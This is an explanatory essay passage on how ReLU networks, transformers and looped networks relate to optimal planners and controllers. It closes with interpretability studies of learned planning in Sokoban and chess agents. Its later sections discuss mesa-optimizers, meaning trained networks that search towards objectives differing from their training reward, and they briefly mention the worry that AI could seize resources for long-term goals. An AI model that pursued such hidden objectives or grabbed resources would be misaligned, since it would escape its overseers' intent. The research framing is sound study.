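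Engineers call the general method model predictive control. At each step, the controller computes the best sequence of actions for a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon, within limits on the actions and the system's states. It carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Chemical plants, power systems and robots use such controllers.

The optimal first action is a piecewise linear function of the starting state whenever the next state depends linearly on the current state and action, the limits are linear inequalities, and the cost is quadratic, with any nonzero action adding to it. If we guess which limits the best plan reaches, we can treat those limits as equations and set the remaining derivatives of the cost to zero. These equations are all linear because the cost is quadratic, so the plan that solves them is a linear function of the starting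 state. The guess is correct for the starting states where the solution satisfies some further linear inequalities, and these states form a flat-sided region. There are finitely many possible guesses, so there are finitely many regions. The list of limits that the plan reaches plays the same role as the activation pattern of a ReLU network. The argument also works if the target is part of the input.

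Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002), in *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, proved that the optimal action is a continuous piecewise linear function of the state for both finite and infinite horizons. They also gave an algorithm for computing the pieces in advance. The controller can then find the region that contains the current state and apply the linear rule stored for it, without solving an optimization problem while it runs. This method, called explicit model predictive control, uses a lookup table of linear rules. Such a table can therefore give the actions of an optimal planner rather than only repeat stored actions.

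### Training networks to match the planner

A practical drawback of explicit control is that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the horizon and the number of constraints. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, proposed ReLU networks as a more compact form. Such networks can represent the optimal law exactly, by the theorem of Arora and colleagues, and Karg and Lucia derived a network size that is always sufficient. Any continuous piecewise linear function with a single output is the difference of two convex ones, whose graphs bend only upwards. A convex piecewise linear function is the maximum of its linear pieces, and by an earlier theorem of Hanin's, a ReLU network one unit wider than the number of inputs can compute that maximum with one layer per piece. Their construction therefore uses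 two networks for each action and subtracts one output from the other. The formula for the one-step push is already a difference of two convex functions, −1 + ReLU(z + 1) and ReLU(z − 1).

For a law with thousands of pieces, the exact construction could be extremely deep. In their simulations, Karg and Lucia instead trained small networks on tens of thousands of states for which a solver had found the best action. One task was to bring two masses on springs to rest by pushing one of them, with a planning horizon of seven steps. The other was to balance a pendulum on a moving cart, with a horizon of ten steps. They ran each controller 10,000 times and compared how long each took to settle the system.

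| Task | Controller | Memory | Extra settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | exact law, 2,317 regions | 691.9 kB | none |
| Masses | six layers of 6 units | 1.93 kB | 1.5% |
| Masses | one layer of 43 units | 2.02 kB | 12.5% |
| Pendulum | exact law, 1,638 regions | 444.7 kB | none |
| Pendulum | six layers of 10 units | 4.77 kB | 3.8% |
| Pendulum | one layer of 120 units | 5.63 kB | 6.0% |

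The deep network for the masses has only 247 weights and biases, about one for every nine regions of the exact law it approximates, and runs in 1.6 milliseconds on a cheap microcontroller. But small errors matter when the best action lies close to a limit. Compared with the exact laws, the networks kept the system within its limits from 2.3 percent fewer starting states for the masses and 4.9 percent fewer for the pendulum.

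More recent work can bound such errors everywhere, at least for small systems. Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, studied a controller that brings an object on a line to rest at the origin, planning ten steps ahead with limits on position, speed and force. The exact law has 115 regions. They trained a network with three layers of eight units, 177 constants in total, to match a version of the law that stays slightly inside the force limits. They then used an exact optimization method to show that the network's error was at most 0.0000143 over a wide set of starting states. From this they proved that the network always brings the object into a small area around the origin. In 60 simulated runs from near the edge of the set, the object entered that area within nine steps and then continued to the origin.

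Li and You also proved a general theorem that gives a sufficient network size. For this problem, that size is about 10¹⁵ constants, though training succeeded with far fewer.

These results show that a trained ReLU network can pursue a stated goal almost optimally from a wide range of starting points. However, the systems tested are simple, and for most nonlinear systems the optimal law is not exactly piecewise linear, so a ReLU network can only approximate it. The networks also learned by copying a solver's answers, so the results don't show that an agent trained by trial and error would learn an optimal law.

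### Shortest routes, spanning trees and flows

Planning often means choosing between separate options, such as one road or another. A single ReLU can find the smaller of two numbers, much as it finds the larger:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

If a is larger, the ReLU removes the excess. If b is larger, the ReLU is off and a remains.

Take a map with a start S, a destination T and two towns, P and Q. The roads are S to P (length a), S to Q (b), P to Q (c), P to T (d) and Q to T (e). The shortest distance to Q is the smaller of b and a + c, and the shortest distance to T is the smaller of a + d and the distance to Q plus e. Two ReLUs, one after the other, compute both:

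q = b − ReLU(b − (a + c)),
t = (a + d) − ReLU((a + d) − (q + e)).

With lengths a = 2, b = 5, c = 1, d = 7 and e = 3, the first line gives q = 5 − 2 = 3 and the second gives t = 9 − 3 = 6. This is the length of the route through P and then Q. If roadworks lengthen c to 4, then q = 5 and t = 8, and the best route goes directly to Q.

A different network could add up the lengths of all three routes and take the smallest total. It would give the same answer for every set of road lengths. But on larger maps the number of routes can grow exponentially, and this network would grow with it, while a network that works out distances town by town stays small.

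Hertrich and Sering (2021), in *ReLU Neural Networks of Polynomial Size for Exact Maximum Flow Computation*, proved similar results for two harder problems. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cheapest cabling that joins a group of houses. For n points, a ReLU network of size O(n³) computes the tree's total cost from the costs of the links, where O(n³) means that the number of units grows no faster than a constant times n³. A maximum flow is the most that can pass from a source to a destination through pipes of limited capacity. For n points and m pipes, a ReLU network of size O(m²n²) computes how much should flow through each pipe from the pipes' capacities. The weights come from a proof rather than from training, and the answers are exact for all real-valued costs and capacities.

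Standard methods for both problems choose their next step by comparing numbers, so a tiny change in the input can make intermediate results jump. A ReLU network cannot reproduce these jumps because it is continuous. Hertrich and Sering therefore devised a maximum flow algorithm that uses only weighted sums and maxima. It is slower than standard algorithms on an ordinary computer, but each of its operations translates directly into ReLU units.

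Continuity also explains why one network gives only the cost of the tree, while the other gives the flow itself. If two links cost almost the same, a tiny change in cost can swap one for the other in the cheapest tree. The total cost hardly changes, but a list that marks each link as 1 (in the tree) or 0 (out) jumps. The choice can still be read from the network's linear rules. In the road example, t equals a + c + e in one region and b + e in another, so the terms in each region's rule are the roads on the best route.

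Piecewise linearity therefore prevents a network's output from switching abruptly between choices as its inputs vary continuously. This matters little in practice, because a program can compare the network's scores and pick the best option. It matters even less when all inputs are yes or no, because ReLU units can then act as logic gates, as Hertrich and Sering point out. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, "a and b" is ReLU(a + b − 1), "a or b" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), and "not a" is 1 − a. A large enough ReLU network can therefore carry out any procedure that a fixed circuit of such gates can, including a search through the possible moves of a game to a set depth.

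### Describing any network as an optimizer

Behaving like a planner does not show that a network contains an optimizer. *Every Continuous Piecewise Affine Function Can Be Obtained by Solving a Parametric Linear Program* (Hempel, Goulart and Lygeros, 2013) proves a theorem in the opposite direction, which covers every continuous piecewise linear function, not only those that behave like planners. Each output of such a function is a fixed weighted sum of the variables that solve some parametric linear program. A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities, and it is parametric if the inequalities shift with an input p. For a function with n outputs, the program needs at most 2n variables.

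Their one-dimensional example is a function shaped like a W, for p between −2 and 2:

| p | f(p) |
|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | −2p − 3 |
| −1 to 0 | 2.2p + 1.2 |
| 0 to 1 | −2.2p + 1.2 |
| 1 to 2 | 2p − 3 |

The function bends upwards at −1 and 1 and downwards at 0. Hempel and colleagues write it as the difference of two convex functions. The first is the largest of −4.2p − 1.8, 2.4 and 4.2p − 1.8, and the second is the larger of −2.2p + 1.2 and 2.2p + 1.2. The linear program has one variable for each. It minimizes z₁ − z₂ subject to

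- z₁ ≥ −4.2p − 1.8, z₁ ≥ 2.4 and z₁ ≥ 4.2p − 1.8
- z₂ ≤ 2.2p − 1.2 and z₂ ≤ −2.2p − 1.2

Minimizing z₁ − z₂ sets z₁ to the highest of its three lower limits and z₂ to the lower of its two upper limits. Their sum is f. At p = 0.5, for example, z₁ = 2.4 and z₂ = −2.3, so f = 0.1, as in the table.

All the information about f in this program is in the inequalities, which just list its linear pieces, and none is in the objective. Hempel and colleagues prove that any positive weight on z₁ and any negative weight on z₂ give the same result, and that the same objective works for every other continuous piecewise linear function with one output. To compute the "exclusive or" network this way, one minimizes z₁ − z₂ with z₁ at least as large as 0, x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and z₂ no larger than 0 and 2 − 2x₁ − 2x₂, then adds the two variables. The agent that always goes to the coin at position c minimizes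 z subject to z ≥ c, and the agent that always goes to the exit at w minimizes z subject to z ≥ w, so in this form the two agents have the same objective.

Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka (2020), in *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC*, connected this theorem to ReLU networks, which compute functions of this kind. The outputs of every trained ReLU network can therefore be described as the result of optimization.

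Inferring objectives from behaviour can still be informative if something restricts which objectives are possible. Economists, for instance, have tried to infer traders' hidden preferences from their market behaviour. Such methods generally take the constraints as known, whereas Hempel and colleagues can choose any constraints that reproduce the function. A goal also explains something if it predicts behaviour that wasn't used to infer it, as the preference scores did in Brown and Young's mazes.

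### One function, several procedures

A function specifies which output goes with each input. A procedure is a series of steps for getting from one to the other, and many procedures can compute the same function. In the one-step problem, the two-unit network goes straight to the answer. Another network could start with a guess of u = 0 and improve it. The slope of the cost at u is 4u − 2(g − x), and subtracting an eighth of the slope from the guess, then clipping the result, gives

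new u = clip(u/2 + (g − x)/4).

If the target is 1 away, the guesses are 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, approaching 0.5. Each round takes two ReLU units for the clipping, plus a few to pass the distance along, so ten rounds make a ten-layer network with an error below 0.0005. This network tries a series of candidate actions and uses the cost to improve them, so it comes much closer than the two-unit network to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. However, if each round subtracts a quarter of the slope instead of an eighth, the first guess is already exact, and the procedure reduces to the stored formula.

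*ReLU-QP* (Bishop, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds a full-scale solver by rewriting a standard method for quadratic optimization problems as a deep ReLU network with the same weights in every layer. Each layer performs one round of the method by multiplying the current values by a matrix, adding a constant and clipping the result to the problem's limits. The full program also checks when to stop and sometimes switches to another precomputed matrix. In simulation, the solver kept a humanoid robot balanced on one foot, solving the planning problem up to 2,600 times a second. Every layer revises the whole plan, so the layers do not correspond to the steps of a planning horizon, a possibility Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka had asked about.

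The solver of Bishop and colleagues and the stored law of Bemporad and colleagues can compute the same function, up to a small numerical error. In that case, an observer who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell which one was running. The stored law also comes from optimization, but that optimization was done before the controller was switched on. As long as their outputs agree, someone worried about where a robot will go has equal reason to worry about either.

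Looking inside the network can help, but it's easy to misread what is there. The four-unit network for the two-push problem outputs only the first push. Yet the formula

u₁ = −½ + ⅓·ReLU(d + 1.5) − ⅓·ReLU(d − 1.5)

gives the second push exactly, using two units that the network already has. A researcher who looked for the second push with a linear formula would find it with perfect accuracy, although the network never tries out different plans or compares their costs. To show that a network searches, researchers would need evidence that it forms candidates, evaluates them and uses the results to choose, which is what studies of planning inside trained networks look for.

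Whether actions come from a solver or a stored law matters more when the problem changes. Suppose a new battery raises the limit on the second push to 1. An engineer using a solver changes only that limit, and the actions are optimal again. In the stored law, the creases at ±1.5 and ±2.5 have to move to ±3, the output weights have to change, and two of the four units become unnecessary. In larger problems, the stored law can change more drastically. In *Fixed Complexity Explicit Model Predictive Control*, Jones and Zeilinger show a problem with two state variables and one action whose exact law has 11, 39 or 315 regions, depending only on how heavily the cost function penalizes effort. A solver can handle each of these penalties without a new table of regions.

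The procedure also matters when more than one rule fits the training data, as with the coin and the exit. If the target in the one-step problem is never more than 2 away during training, the single linear rule (g − x)/2 fits every example, but it gives a push of 5 when the target is 10 away. A solver with the limit built in would still give the correct push of 1.

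## How far the picture covers transformers and agents that act in steps

The exact results about linear regions apply to networks built only from ReLUs and weighted sums. Most language models are transformers, which contain several other operations. Agents built on these models also run the network many times, and each output changes the next input. Only some facts about piecewise linear networks carry over to such systems.

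### Which parts of a transformer are curved

A transformer represents each token of a text as a list of numbers and revises the lists layer by layer. Within a layer, attention mixes information between tokens, and then a feedforward network, much like the networks described so far, processes each token separately.

In attention, each token's list x gives rise to a query q, a key k and a value v, all of them linear functions of x. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values,

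w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where w_j = e^(q_i·k_j) / (e^(q_i·k₁) + e^(q_i·k₂) + …).

The attention score q·k multiplies one function of the input by another, and most models also divide the result by a constant. The softmax, which is nonlinear, then turns the scores into weights. These weights multiply the values, which also depend on the input.

Take two tokens with one number each, x and 0, and let the query, key and value all equal that number. The first token's scores are x² for itself and 0 for the other token, so its output is

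f(x) = x · e^(x²) / (e^(x²) + 1).

The slope of f changes continuously from 0.5 at x = 0 to about 1.12 at x = 1, so it takes every value in between. A piecewise linear function has only finitely many slopes, so f is not piecewise linear. Removing the softmax would not make it piecewise linear, because if the raw scores multiplied the values directly, the output would be x² · x = x³.

Villani and McBurney (2024), in *The Topos of Transformer Networks*, describe attention as choosing a set of weights and then applying them. A ReLU network also chooses a linear rule for each input, but from a finite set, while attention computes its weights from the input and can produce infinitely many rules. They suggest that transformers are "higher-order reasoners". They infer this from the mathematical category in which they place transformers, and did not test how well any model reasons.

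Normalization is curved too, because it divides a list of numbers by a measure of their spread or size. Many language models replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, or with SwiGLU, which the Llama 3 models use. A SwiGLU unit forms two weighted sums, a and b, and outputs Swish(a) · b, where Swish(a) = a · s(a) and s is the sigmoid function. Even with a ReLU in place of Swish, the output would be quadratic wherever a is positive.

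Two SwiGLU units can compute x² exactly. Let the first have a = b = x and the second a = b = −x. Since s(x) + s(−x) = 1, their outputs add up to

x² · s(x) + x² · s(−x) = x².

The ReLU, sigmoid and GELU networks of Rocha and colleagues failed to extrapolate this function. Training would still have to find these weights, and normalization restricts the inputs to such units in a real transformer. But the rule that a network must eventually continue in a straight line does not hold for SwiGLU networks in general.

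### Transformers that copy piecewise linear functions

Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026) proved in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* that transformers can nevertheless reproduce any continuous piecewise linear function, the kind ReLU networks compute, on a bounded set of inputs. The match is exact if attention uses "hardmax", which puts all the weight on the highest score. With softmax, it can be as close as desired.

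The construction uses attention to find a maximum. Suppose the query is the constant 1 and each token's key and value are the same number, so that each token's score equals its value. The scores are then linear in the input, and attention gives the most weight to the largest number. For the numbers 1 and 2, the weighted average is 1.73. Multiplying the scores by 10 before computing the weights raises the average to 1.99995. As the multiplier grows, the average approaches the maximum.

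Like Karg and Lucia, Gu and colleagues build the function by subtracting one maximum of linear functions from another. The feedforward steps compute what each token contributes to each linear function. One attention step adds up these contributions, and another takes the maximum.

Copying a ReLU network with D hidden layers takes 3D + 1 transformer layers, so four are enough for the "exclusive or" network. The general theorem, which uses only the number of pieces, gives a far deeper transformer, with 50,418 layers for a function that has seven pieces and takes two tokens of one number each.

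Transformers have no linear regions, so Gu and colleagues count the regions of the piecewise linear functions that a given architecture can approximate. They prove that this number can grow exponentially with depth. Their transformers have ReLU feedforward networks and no normalization, so the theorems don't directly apply to commercial models.

The result implies that if a ReLU network can compute a planning law on a bounded set of inputs, some transformer can at least approximate it there. The converse does not follow, so a limit on ReLU networks, such as having finitely many pieces, need not apply to transformers.

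### What one token does alone

When a transformer reads only one token, that token's attention weight is 1, so attention reduces to multiplying by fixed matrices. Ma and Wolfinger (2026) use this in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* to prove that such a transformer is piecewise linear if its feedforward networks use ReLU or a similar function.

The theorem leaves out normalization. Ma and Wolfinger remark that a common type, RMSNorm, only rescales each list of numbers and so preserves the regions, but this is too generous. Suppose a unit with weights w and bias b reads the normalized version of a list x with n entries. The unit switches on where

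w · x + b · |x| / √n = 0,

where |x| is the length of x. This boundary is generally curved unless b is zero. Even if b is zero, the normalized values are still a curved function of x.

Ma and Wolfinger replace smooth activation functions with small ReLU networks that stay close to the originals on a chosen dataset. This is reasonable for studying ordinary text, but we can learn little from it about out-of-distribution inputs, because the replacements are not guaranteed to stay close to the originals outside that dataset.

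One part of the piecewise linear picture holds for real language models whatever their activation function. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score that is linear in the list of numbers the layer receives, and the token with the highest score is the most likely to come next. The space of these lists therefore divides into convex, flat-sided cells, with a single most likely token throughout each cell.

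When the input has several tokens, Ma and Wolfinger split each attention step into what the token would contribute alone and a push from the rest of the text. That push can move the token into a region that leads to a different answer. To see where a token is heading at a given layer, they block attention to other tokens from that layer on and run the remaining layers.

One test of this method used prompts describing a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, followed by "The Louvre Museum is located in the city of". Most models named one of the two irrelevant cities more than 90 percent of the time. On prompts of this kind about Paris, the small model Phi-2 never gave the right answer, but the method recovered it from layer 20 in 56 percent of cases. The method worked less well on some other models, and its lowest rate was 6 percent, for one model on prompts about London.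 The misleading context acts through tokens' influence on one another, which the piecewise linear analysis leaves out.

### A linear rule for one input

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) describes a way to find a linear rule that reproduces the output of a complete language model, including its curved parts, for one particular text. Once the model has processed the text, the method fixes the attention weights, the divisors in the normalization steps and the curved factor in each activation function at the values they took. The remaining computation is linear in the input. For models of up to 70 billion parameters, the rule matched the model's output with an error of about one part in a million at standard precision.

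The same method works on the two-token example. At x = 1, the first token's attention weight on itself is 0.731. Fixing it there gives the rule 0.731x:

| x | Attention output | Rule fixed at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.366 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.847 | 0.804 |
| 2 | 1.964 | 1.462 |
| 3 | 3.000 | 2.193 |

The rule gives the exact output at x = 1 but the wrong output everywhere else in the table. Its slope is wrong even at x = 1, where the true slope is 1.12. In a ReLU network, the rule for a region gives the right output and slope throughout that region.

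Matching a function exactly at a single input is also easy. For any function f and nonzero number x, multiplying x by f(x)/x gives f(x). This works for a random function as well as a simple one, so an exact match is no evidence that the function is simple. Golden points out that the linear rules fail even close to the original input, and that each new text needs a new rule. Finding that rule requires running the model on the new text, which already gives the answer, so a table of such rules could not predict what a model will do on a text it has not yet processed.

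The rules are more useful for explaining an answer afterwards. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that only a few directions in the input had much effect. Some corresponded to the words "bridge" and "Marin", and the strongest output directions corresponded to possible next words such as "most" and "one".

### Networks that run in loops

A language model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. An agent may also run programs, read the results and save notes. Its behaviour comes from an iterated map, a function applied repeatedly to its own results, with new information arriving along the way.

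Repetition removes some limits of a single run. No ReLU network that runs once can tell odd from even for every whole number, because the answer alternates forever and the network has only finitely many pieces. But consider the three-unit network

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2).

Suppose a piecewise linear network leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and subtracts 2 from any larger whole number. Running it repeatedly turns 7 into 5, then 3, then 1, where it stays. For any whole number, the loop ends at 0 if the number is even and 1 if it is odd. Subtracting 2 is the right step for every number above 1, so larger numbers only take more steps.

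Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved that a looped network with a fixed, finite number of units can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory, and it can carry out any procedure that an ordinary computer program can. The network's activation function is 0 below 0, 1 above 1 and a straight line in between, which equals ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1).

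The network stores its memory in the digits of fractions. A stack is a list in which only the top entry is accessible, and two stacks can serve as a Turing machine's memory. To put a bit (0 or 1) on top of a stack stored as the fraction s, the network replaces s with s/4 + 1/4 for a 0 or s/4 + 3/4 for a 1. Starting from an empty stack (s = 0), adding a 0 gives 1/4, and then adding a 1 gives 13/16. To read the top bit, the network computes 4s − 2, which is 1.25 here, and its activation function turns that into 1. To remove that bit, it computes 4s − 3, which gives 1/4 again.

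The theorem requires rational weights (ratios of whole numbers), arithmetic with unlimited precision, and unlimited time. Real networks don't meet the last two conditions. A standard 32-bit number has about 24 binary digits of precision, and each stored bit uses two of them, so the number could hold only about 12 bits. An agent can store more by writing to files, but its storage is still finite. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. As Rocha and colleagues point out, Turing completeness describes what an architecture could compute with the right weights, and training may not find them.

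Still, a complete list of linear regions and their rules isn't enough to decide, in general, whether one of these idealized looped networks will ever reach a particular state. The networks can run any program, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A real computer has finitely many possible states, so the question is answerable in principle, but there are usually far too many states to check.

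Loops can also magnify mistakes. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies any earlier error by at most L. A bound derived by Rocha and colleagues then limits the error after n steps to

ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

If each step adds an error of at most ε = 0.0001 and multiplies the existing error by at most L = 2, the total error after 20 steps is at most about 105. If L is 1/2, the total never exceeds 0.0002. A controller that observes its position and plans again after each move can keep old errors small in this way. Choosing a token also discards small numerical errors, unless they change which token is chosen. But a wrong token stays in the text and can cause errors at every later step.

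### Do linear regions limit language models?

Rocha and colleagues extend their argument about extrapolation to language models. They propose that a computed quantity inherits the limits of every fitted component on its path from input to output. Every transformer layer contains a feedforward network, so they conclude that transformers have the "same region geometry" as simpler networks. In their view, this makes language models more likely to match patterns on unfamiliar inputs than to combine rules in new ways.

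The geometry doesn't support such a broad claim. The feedforward network in many current models computes a curved function, and SwiGLU units can represent functions that no ReLU network can. Normalization also keeps the feedforward network's inputs within a limited range, as Rocha and colleagues acknowledge. An unfamiliar question, like the blue door in the maze, doesn't have to involve unusually large numbers.

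Rocha and colleagues' second argument concerns rules that should apply to anything, such as "a parent of a parent is a grandparent". If a network stores each person as a separately fitted list of numbers, it has no list for a stranger and can't apply the rule. But language models represent unfamiliar names with familiar tokens, so they have numbers for those names too. Rocha and colleagues limit this argument to networks that store each entity separately, and describe another network, with an external memory, that applied learned rules to new objects almost perfectly.

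They also cite tests in which language models did much worse after researchers altered word problems or replaced familiar names with invented ones. Those results are evidence about the models tested, regardless of the shape of their regions, and newer models may do better.

Recent mathematics is a much harder test. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

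In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the logic. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran further checks that also confirmed a more general version of the hypothesis and showed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

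In September of that year, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote out its results in Lean, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

Systems built on language models have solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, even if linear regions make these models more prone to pattern matching. No model could have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training data, because none existed. The proof draws on published results, but each step must follow from earlier ones, so it requires the kind of combination that Rocha and colleagues expect language models to struggle with.

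Rocha and colleagues don't discuss language models that call tools, but they might reply with their rule that a fitted network may propose candidates as long as something exact produces the final result. On this view, Lean guarantees that the proof is correct, and Claude only helped to search for it. They also cite an experiment in which networks of the same design learned to solve visual puzzles either by writing a program for each puzzle or by predicting the answer directly. The networks that wrote programs did better at precise calculation and at combining several ideas, while those that predicted answers did better on fuzzier visual concepts.

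The reply is right about where the guarantee comes from, but Lean only accepts or rejects the proofs it receives. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to fill 100 positions with symbols from an alphabet of 50, so a search for even a short proof fails unless most of its proposals are sensible. Making sensible proposals about an unsolved problem is a form of generalization to new inputs. Similarly, the networks that wrote programs had to find the right program for a puzzle they had not seen.

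Accepting the reply would also weaken the deflationary argument, because the limit would then not apply to agents with exact tools, and many agents can already run programs. But mathematics is unusually favourable because a computer can check every step. An agent that negotiates a contract or manages a laboratory has no equivalent of Lean to reject its mistakes before it acts on them.

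## Planning found inside trained networks

A network can prove a theorem or solve a puzzle by searching for the answer or by applying rules of thumb that usually lead to the same answer, and we can't tell which it did from the answer alone. Researchers have looked for search inside networks that nobody programmed to search, and their most detailed evidence comes from a puzzle game.

### Reading plans in a Sokoban player

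In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box sits on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure. The network keeps a memory from one move to the next and runs through its three layers three times before each move. Each layer's memory consists of 32 "channels", grids with one number per square of the board.

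Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. To find plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a fact from a network's activations. One kind of probe predicted, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Probes given a 3-by-3 patch of the second layer's memory scored about 0.93 for each direction, where 1 is perfect. Probes given the same patch of the board itself scored only about 0.4, so the memory held information about future pushes that a linear formula could not get from the nearby squares.

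Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed course when the first route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, the plans became more accurate as the network did more computation.

A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one by changing its memory. They added the pattern the probe had learned for "never" on squares along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for a step or push in that direction. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar size. The table shows the share of 200 levels of each kind that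 the agent solved by the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans help cause the agent's moves. They also became readable at about the point in training when the agent began solving more levels with extra time before its first move.

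### How the plans grow and disappear

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a network of the same design and found that they could read many channels without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will later move right. They identified 59 of the 96 channels as "path channels", which hold the plan. Some cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can store two pushes that start from the same square at different times and go in different directions.

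The network builds its plans with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and mark the squares next to them. Others extend each mark by one square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Suppose a box on square 1 of a corridor has to reach a target on square 7. The finished plan must mark squares 1 to 6. If the marks start on squares 1 and 6, they cover squares 1, 2, 5 and 6 after one round of extension and all six squares after two. The kernels that continue a path straight are stronger than those that turn it, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

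Walls produce negative numbers, which stop a path from growing through them. The extension kernels also carry these negative numbers back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets another route emerge. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target passed a junction, turned and hit a wall. It then faded back towards the junction, where a different branch grew and reached the box. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the path did not fade, and the network kept planning a route through the wall. They made the same change in 512 levels, at points where a plan was about to fade. This prevented the fading in 85 percent of cases for the long-term channels and 49 percent for the short-term ones.

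If a box has two equally good routes, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only one route stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels remembered from the previous step, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent. They also tried to change the agent's move by rewriting the channels. This worked in 86.3 percent of attempts with the box channels and 53.2 percent with the agent channels, which matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. Interventions using earlier probes worked less often, in 82.5 and 20.7 percent of attempts respectively, partly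 because those probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Knowing the mechanism also helped explain a failure on larger boards. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and it could solve a certain zigzag level up to size 15 but no larger. The marks faded as the path grew longer, so the two ends never joined. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let the network solve the level up to size 25.

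This network is not piecewise linear, because its recurrent layers use the sigmoid and tanh functions and multiply the results together. But planning doesn't seem to require curved functions. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built as a ResNet, a design that usually uses ReLUs.

### Does the Sokoban network have a goal?

The research began as a search for mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves search for ways to meet an objective. In the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) predicted that the network would contain candidate plans and evaluations of how good they were. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues now call the network "a mesa-optimizer model organism". Like a fruit fly in biology, it is a simple case that researchers can study closely. It has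 about one hundredth as many weights and biases as the small language model GPT-2. It learned to pace in circles before pushing a box, which gives it more time to compute a plan.

The evidence for search is strong, because the network forms alternative routes, drops bad ones and selects one of the rest. It's less clear that the network has an objective. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires the network to represent its objective explicitly. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the numbers in the path channels also act as a kind of value, since targets make them positive, obstacles make them negative, and the network selects the strongest route.

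These values don't match the reward used in training. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step, which should favour short routes, but the path channels don't measure a route's length. The network usually chooses short routes only because their two ends meet sooner. In one test, two partly finished routes were placed in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

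Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Whether their network qualifies depends on how explicit an objective has to be, since its preference for short routes comes from the way paths grow rather than from a stored measure of success. The plans they decoded concern only moves on the current board. Garriga-Alonso originally worried about AI that might seize resources to achieve long-term goals, and a network that plays Sokoban provides no evidence of that. The researchers can't yet explain some of the network's behavior, such as how it decides to switch from one box to another.

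### Look-ahead in chess

Before the Sokoban mechanism was known, the best evidence of learned look-ahead in a complex game came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a network with a separate search procedure. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied how the network picks a move without the search, using 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker version could not. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again.

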